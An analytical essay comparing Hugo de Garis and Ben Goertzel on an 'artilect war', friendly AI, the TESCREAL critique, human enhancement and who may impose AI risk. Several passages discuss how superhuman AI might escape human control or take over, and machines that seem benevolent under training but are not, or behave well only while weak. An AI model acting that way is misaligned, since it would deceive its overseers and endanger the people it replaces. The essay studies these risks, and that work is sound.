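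But other terms in an equation can outweigh them. Suppose, for illustration, that 8 billion legacy humans want to keep the Earth as it is and 8 trillion new minds want to turn it into computers. If every mind's choice counts equally, the humans lose by a thousand to one. Goertzel's rule for conflicts makes their position worse, since the new minds would probably get more joy and growth out of the planet. Unlike de Garis's Cosmists, Goertzel does not set a rate of exchange between humans and machines, but his rule can lead to the same result.

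So choice protects legacy humans when leaving them alone requires little sacrifice from other minds, but it does not give them an absolute right. Goertzel expected any permanent guarantee of human well-being to be "bloody hard to come by". He thought it more feasible to come close to guaranteeing a peaceful "controlled ascent" for people who wanted to transform themselves gradually, which offers little reassurance to people who do not want to transform.

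In 2004 Goertzel listed three ways to proceed without a guarantee: lie about it, go ahead against most people's will, or persuade them that the rewards justified the risk. He chose persuasion. In the same essay he toyed with a "Tao of Speciecide", in which a species recognizes that its time has come and ends itself gracefully. He admitted he was being deliberately outrageous and said he would never act against his own species. But he called his wish for humanity to survive a personal bias, and he thought leaving the universe a legacy of joyous growth was far more important than the human race continuing for millions of years.

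### The TESCREAL criticism

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres see ideas like these as part of a larger and more harmful tradition. In a 2024 paper, presented on the *The TESCREAL Bundle* page of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they grouped modern Cosmism with six other ideologies. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They traced much of the drive to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement and argued that many of the movement's discriminatory attitudes remain. In its summary of the paper, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains that the link is transhumanism, which 20th-century eugenicists first developed.

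Goertzel's own book supports part of the grouping. He listed Cosmism with Singularitarianism, Extropianism and transhumanism, and left the differences to "future sociologists with too much time on their hands". The rest of the bundle fits him less well. Yudkowsky, his opponent in 2004, was a founder of the Rationalist movement and has since called for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. R.U. Sirius, a writer long associated with transhumanism, raised a related doubt when he asked Torres, in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, whether many people really accept the whole bundle.

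The comparison with eugenics is partly fair. Goertzel ranks kinds of mind by how richly they can experience the world, and he suggests that if people go on fighting after scarcity ends, the only cure will be to modify the human brain. But the eugenicists' worst crimes involved force, which he rejects. An idea's ancestry also doesn't show that it is wrong. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to the critics and traces their rhetoric to theological and ideological debates of the early and mid-20th century, so an argument from ancestry would count against them too.

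Ozy Brennan defended several of the movements in Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan wrote that Torres's main argument for calling them dangerous is their fondness for wild thought experiments, and replied that moral philosophy is full of these. That reply would be a good defense of Goertzel's two worlds, which are also a thought experiment, if he were only a philosopher. But he also proposed building the values behind his answer into a machine that might be able to act on them.

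In the abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres also made the more practical objection that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose but cannot properly test something as undefined as AGI for safety. If they are right, Goertzel cannot follow his plan to experiment first and decide later. Companies do now test general-purpose models for particular dangers, such as helping someone make a weapon, but it is much harder to test for the dangers of a mind whose plans nobody can foresee.

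### "We Versus Us"

Goertzel hoped for a voluntary transition, but he did not dismiss de Garis's war. In the chapter "We Versus Us", he hoped that his friend's "dark vision" would never come to pass, but could not deny that violence might one day break out between people who want to grow into the cosmos and people who want to preserve humanity's traditional boundaries. He saw some truth in Kurzweil's retort that such a war would be short, but thought that opponents of technology might find allies in a high-tech splinter group. In 2004 he had considered it far more likely that radicals would end technological progress by destroying civilization than that people would voluntarily give up that progress.

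Goertzel differs from de Garis mainly in how he expects the conflict to end. He thinks that people will "almost surely" make the dilemma obsolete, though the path "might not entirely be pretty". He compares the present with the age of the early mammals, who struggled from day to day while laying the basis for exciting new forms of life. He means the comparison to be encouraging, but if machines are the new form of life, humans are in the position of the animals that the mammals replaced.

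Goertzel uses the phrase "obsolete the dilemma" to mean changing technology or one's perspective so that a hard choice no longer arises. His examples include abortion, which better birth control or artificial wombs might make unnecessary, and killing animals for food, which lab-grown meat could replace. For society as a whole, he imagines a world of such plenty that communities with different beliefs could live in separate enclaves and have little reason to invade one another.

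This is often good advice, because people do overlook options that would satisfy both sides, but it is much weaker as a forecast. Americans have had the contraceptive pill since 1960 and are still fighting over abortion. Goertzel expected laboratory-grown meat to end a dispute, but it has started a new one. US regulators approved the sale of laboratory-grown chicken in 2023, and within a year Florida and Alabama had passed laws banning such meat.

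Someone asked Goertzel whether he would stop working if he knew that developing AI would directly harm a massive number of people. He answered that a path that necessarily leads to mass destruction is probably not the best one, and that "a better path to AGI can be found". This answer doesn't address the hard case, in which nobody has found a better path and the developers must decide whether to go on.

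The dispute over artilects is harder to make obsolete than the disputes in Goertzel's other examples, because the two sides disagree about the technology meant to end it. An enclave for legacy humans would satisfy the Terrans only if they trusted the superhuman minds outside to leave it alone. They would also need that assurance before anyone built those minds, since de Garis expects the Terrans to attack while they still can. A convincing guarantee of human safety would remove most of their reason to fight, but Goertzel doubts that anyone can give one.

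## What the two disagree about, 2006 to 2026

De Garis and Goertzel both doubt that anyone can guarantee human safety, but this troubles de Garis far more. Goertzel thinks that careful developers can make a good outcome likely, and that halting development is dangerous too. De Garis thinks hopes of keeping artilects friendly are childish.

### A long conversation

In his profile *Hugo de Garis*, from about 2001, Goertzel doubted the war forecast but called the dilemma behind it "real and inescapable". In October 2006 he asked the members of a mailing list on AGI whether they really found de Garis's scenario implausible. One of them thought a war between lovers of chocolate and strawberry ice cream was more likely. Another brought up the Luddites, the English textile workers who wrecked mills in 1811 and 1812. The Luddites show that people will fight over a technology, but the British government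 crushed them within a few years and the mills kept running.

*Singularity or Bust* (Danaylov, 2013) describes a documentary of the same name, for which the film-maker Raj Dye followed the two men around Hong Kong and Xiamen in the summer of 2009. From late 2010 Goertzel interviewed colleagues by email for H+ Magazine, an online transhumanist publication. He collected the interviews in *Between Ape and Artilect* (Goertzel, 2013), whose title borrows the word "artilect" from his friend de Garis. Three chapters are exchanges with de Garis: "Will There be Cyborgs?", "Is God an Alien Mathematician?" and "Seeking the Sputnik of AGI". De Garis asks the questions in the last of these.

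They talked again in 2025 and 2026 for Future Day, an annual event. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Ben Goertzel responds* (2026), the organizers of the 2026 conversation asked them whether an artilect war is inevitable and whether humanity should accept becoming the "number two" species.

### Can benevolence last?

De Garis made his fullest case against friendly AI in an essay for H+ Magazine's website in August 2012. He attacked transhumanists in general and the Singularity Institute, where Goertzel had once been director of research. 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012) summarized his five arguments.

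De Garis began with the gap in intelligence. He argued that to design a machine that stays friendly through every change it makes to itself, people would have to anticipate the motives of a creature trillions of trillions of times smarter than they are. He called this idea "ridiculous, utterly human oriented, naïve and intellectually contemptible". In 1990 he had written, more mildly, that people "could never be sure" of artilects' attitudes toward them.

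People can know what a machine is trying to do without being able to follow its thinking. A programmer who always loses to her own chess program cannot predict its moves, but she knows it is trying to win. Unlike the chess program, an artilect could rewrite its own aims, but it would usually have a reason not to, because a machine that wants to protect people will protect fewer of them if it stops wanting to. Giving an artilect the right aims is harder than keeping them from changing.

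De Garis's second argument bears on that task. He expected artilects to be vast neural networks, too complex for anyone to understand. People would have to run them to find out what they do, and if one turned out to be unfriendly, it would be too late. This argument has held up well, since developers in 2026 train their largest models instead of writing out their behavior line by line, and learn a great deal about them by running them. But it would be too late only if the first machine to misbehave were already strong enough to overpower everyone. If weaker machines misbehave first, people will have some warning. They may not get that warning, however, because a weak machine may behave well only because it is weak.

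De Garis also pointed to the unpredictability of genetic algorithms, which he knew from his own work. His method kept whichever networks scored best on a test. In his early profile, Goertzel noted that users of de Garis's brain-building computer had to specify exactly which outputs they wanted, and that learning to interact with other minds does not fit this format. Benevolence does not fit it either, since developers can reward a machine for behavior that looks benevolent to the scorer, but the machine may not be benevolent. The same problem arises with other training methods, so de Garis's point does not depend on genetic algorithms.

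His remaining two arguments are weaker. One is that cosmic rays would damage an artilect's molecular circuits and could change its goals. But engineers already protect computers from such errors by storing information redundantly. Suppose a machine keeps three copies of each piece of data and uses the majority value. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption between checks, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about three in a trillion. A superintelligent machine could presumably do better.

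De Garis's other argument is that Terran politicians will ban artilects whatever the Singularity Institute says, so there is no point in funding it. 33rd Square compared this to saying that nobody will ever clone a human because it will be illegal, and replied that someone, somewhere, will do it. Cloning supports that reply less than it seems to, since thirty years after Dolly the sheep nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a human baby. But military rivalry makes AI harder to ban than cloning, as de Garis himself insists. His argument also conflicts with his own forecast, because the Terrans would not need a purge if politicians could reliably stop artilects before anyone was able to build them.

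A few months earlier, in January 2012, Goertzel had responded to related worries in a debate with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel considered a machine that wanted to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Such a machine could be highly intelligent by his own definition, but he felt that its goal was stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that the goal was stupid only by the standard of Goertzel's goals.

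In April, Goertzel developed this feeling into a thesis. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, and gave the example of a superintelligence that cared only about calculating the digits of pi. Goertzel granted that such combinations might be possible in principle but doubted that they were likely in practice. He expected a real machine with such a goal to drift toward a less idiotic one.

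He is right that developers do not choose goals at random, and few investors would pay for a machine devoted to pi. But intelligent people have spent years on pi, so a powerful mind might not find a narrow goal boring. More importantly, a goal that isn't stupid can still be bad for humans. A machine with the goal of understanding the whole universe might take the Earth apart for materials.

Goertzel also told Muehlhauser that people probably could not explain most of what a superhuman mind does in their own terms, any more than a dog can explain a person. If so, it is hard to see how he can be confident that such a mind would be kind. De Garis's first argument is therefore a stronger objection to Goertzel than to Muehlhauser, who was at least trying to work out what follows from a machine having goals at all.

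Goertzel was confident largely because he had a strong intuition that OpenCog, his own AGI design, would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly. Good parenting works on children partly because their brains evolved to respond to affection, and a developer would have to build something similar into a machine. Neither man seems to have changed his mind since. Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* summarizes a recent interview in which de Garis doubted that humanity can guarantee long-term control over machines that keep improving themselves. Goertzel is still optimistic that superintelligence will benefit humanity, and explained why in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a debate hosted by Shapira.

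### Augmented or drowned

If people cannot be sure of controlling superhuman minds, they might try to become them. In a part of his 2012 essay that circulated separately, de Garis (2012), in *Humanity Won’t Be Augmented, It Will Be Drowned*, complained that transhumanists look forward to better memories and longer lives without noticing how small these improvements are beside what is coming. His example was a cubic millimeter of sand, which he said has a quintillion times the computing capacity of a human brain. The sand contains about 8 × 10¹⁹ atoms, so his usual figures (10¹⁵ switches a second for an atom, 10¹⁶ bits a second for a brain) give

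8 × 10¹⁹ × 10¹⁵ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 8 × 10¹⁸

or eight quintillion, a little more than he claimed. The sand computes nothing until someone turns it into a machine. Still, if engineers ever came close to these figures, a tiny implant could do vastly more processing than the brain it was meant to assist.

Goertzel sees merging with machines as a continuation of how people already live. "In some ways, we already operate as human machine-hybrids," he said in Forbes' *Human 2.0*, adding that a caveman would be astounded at how people live with their cars and air conditioners. But a car only makes its driver perhaps twenty times faster than a walker, and the driver can get out. Someone whose implant did nearly all of their thinking would find it much harder to give up.

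Goertzel's hope for a gradual ascent depends on how fast people change. Suppose someone's mental capacity grew by 1% a year, the rate in his example of a self that survives by changing smoothly. They would need about 4,200 years to reach a quintillion times their starting level. If their capacity doubled every year, they would need only 60, but at any moment half of their mind would be less than a year old. Engineers who built artilects directly would not be limited to a pace that preserved anyone's sense of self. A slow ascent might preserve the person, but it would leave them far behind the machines for centuries unless somebody also slowed the machines' development.

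The two men also disagree about whether a person survives enhancement. De Garis judges by proportion, so if only a quintillionth of a mind is human, he considers the human gone. Goertzel judges by continuity. Everyday judgment is closer to Goertzel's view, since an adult has very little in common with the newborn she once was and nobody thinks the newborn died. However, her mind grew out of the newborn's, whereas an implant might come with its own memories and aims already built in. The size of the addition seems to matter less than whether it carries on the old mind's projects and attachments or displaces them, so a small enhancement could destroy a person whom a much larger one would have preserved.

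Even if Goertzel is right about identity, he has shown only that merging could be good for the people who do it. Danaylov reports that de Garis expects a sizable part of humanity to refuse to be "cyborged".

### Who may take the risk?

In his 2008 paper, de Garis has the Terrans call the Cosmists "supremely selfish", because anyone who builds an artilect gambles with the Terrans' lives as well as their own. He presents this as the Terrans' charge, but it applies to his own career too. "I feel I am part of the problem," he said in Goertzel's early profile, and he concluded that he had a strong moral obligation to raise the alarm. He did so for years, but warning people about the risk did not give him their permission to impose it.

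Goertzel answers that inaction is risky too. Muehlhauser opened their debate by listing points on which he thought they agreed, including that humans are already on a risky course, because powerful technologies can destroy them and they are often stupid, and that AGI could itself threaten humanity's existence. Goertzel did not dispute the list. By the end of the debate, he was objecting that the arguments for alarm supported only the weak conclusion that superhuman AI might plausibly kill everyone. That conclusion is enough for a Terran, because most people would want a say in any experiment that might plausibly kill them.

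He also told Muehlhauser that anyone who wanted to halt AGI research would have to whip up hysteria or find much better arguments. This may be a fair prediction, but it would be hard to accept as a moral rule, because it would require the people exposed to a danger to prove their case before the people creating it had to stop.

The argument from the risk of inaction also depends on whether the alternative is never building superhuman AI or building it later. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 10% chance of destroying itself over the next century without superhuman AI, and that building it would eliminate this danger. Compared with never building it, building it improves the odds of survival if its own risk is below 10%. Compared with building it now, waiting ten years would add only about one percentage point of risk from other dangers, assuming the same rate, so the delay would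 be worthwhile if it made the AI safer by more than that.

Goertzel could reply that people will also die while we wait. He and Muehlhauser agree that the right technology could prevent involuntary death, and about 60 million people die every year. If AI would prevent all these deaths from its first day, a year's delay would lead to as many deaths, on average, as a 0.75-percentage-point increase in the risk of killing all 8 billion people now alive. This argument is serious for anyone who believes that AI would end death so quickly, but it is weaker for Goertzel because he concedes that narrower programs could do much of the medical work.

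A permanent ban would also impose a choice on people, including dying people who would gladly take the gamble. Nobody can get unanimous consent for either course, which is a reason to settle the matter through a public process rather than leave it to whoever can build the machines first.

Goertzel preferred persuasion in 2004, but in the debate with Shapira he argued for moving faster, with development spread among many groups. Spreading development would prevent a single company or government from deciding for everybody, but it would also increase the number of people who could make a fatal mistake. If 20 groups each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one would make that mistake would be 64%.

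### Second place

De Garis is divided about what humanity should accept, though his own view is easy to confuse with those he gives the Cosmists. His list of Cosmist arguments includes the claims that human preoccupations seem "pathetic" beside the cosmos and that humanity's destiny is to be a "stepping stone" to a higher form of being. In 2008 he described people who share his ambivalence as awed by what artilects could become and horrified at the prospect of a gigadeath war. They are horrified by what humans would do to one another, not by the loss of human dominance. In 2000 he had said that he was glad to be alive now but feared for his grandchildren, who he thought would probably die in the war.

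De Garis is still torn, according to Lifeboat Foundation's summary of the recent interview, although he now treats existing AI systems almost as intellectual companions. In private he calls himself a Cosmist, which by his own definition commits him to building artilects despite the risk of extinction, but he can accept that risk and still strongly hope that extinction does not happen.

Goertzel is more comfortable than de Garis with humans ranking second to machines, since he expects most people to escape that position by transforming themselves. But he needs some reason why the machines would leave the remaining humans alone.

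That question came up in 2026, when the organizers asked whether people could find a way to live in a universe that "still finds us aesthetically pleasing". The moderator, Adam Ford, raised AI's moral motivation, and Goertzel then spoke for nearly ten minutes on whether a superintelligence would show "indifference or compassion".

Human treatment of butterflies suggests how much protection beauty offers. The large blue was among the most admired butterflies in Britain, and it died out there in 1979 despite decades of effort to save it. Conservationists had not understood that its caterpillars depend on one species of ant, which needs closely grazed grass. They later reintroduced the butterfly from Sweden. A superintelligence would be less likely to make that kind of mistake. But admirers of the large blue are content with thriving colonies at a limited number of sites, and few feel they owe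 anything to each butterfly. A machine that valued humans for their beauty might keep only a few thousand. People would also need it to have moral reasons to protect them, and to care about each of them.

Artilects that are indifferent to humans would not necessarily destroy them. In de Garis's 2008 paper, the best that Terran politicians can hope for is that the artilects will leave the planet "in search of bigger things" and ignore humans. Once machines had spread through the solar system, they would give up very little by sparing humanity, because the Earth has about 0.2% of the mass of the planets and receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Even slight compassion might be enough to make them do so.

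The machines would start on Earth, however, where the nearest land, power and materials are the ones people rely on. At first they would have a practical reason to cooperate, since they would need humans to run the mines and power stations. People would depend most on the machines' compassion later, when the machines no longer needed their help but had not yet found resources elsewhere.
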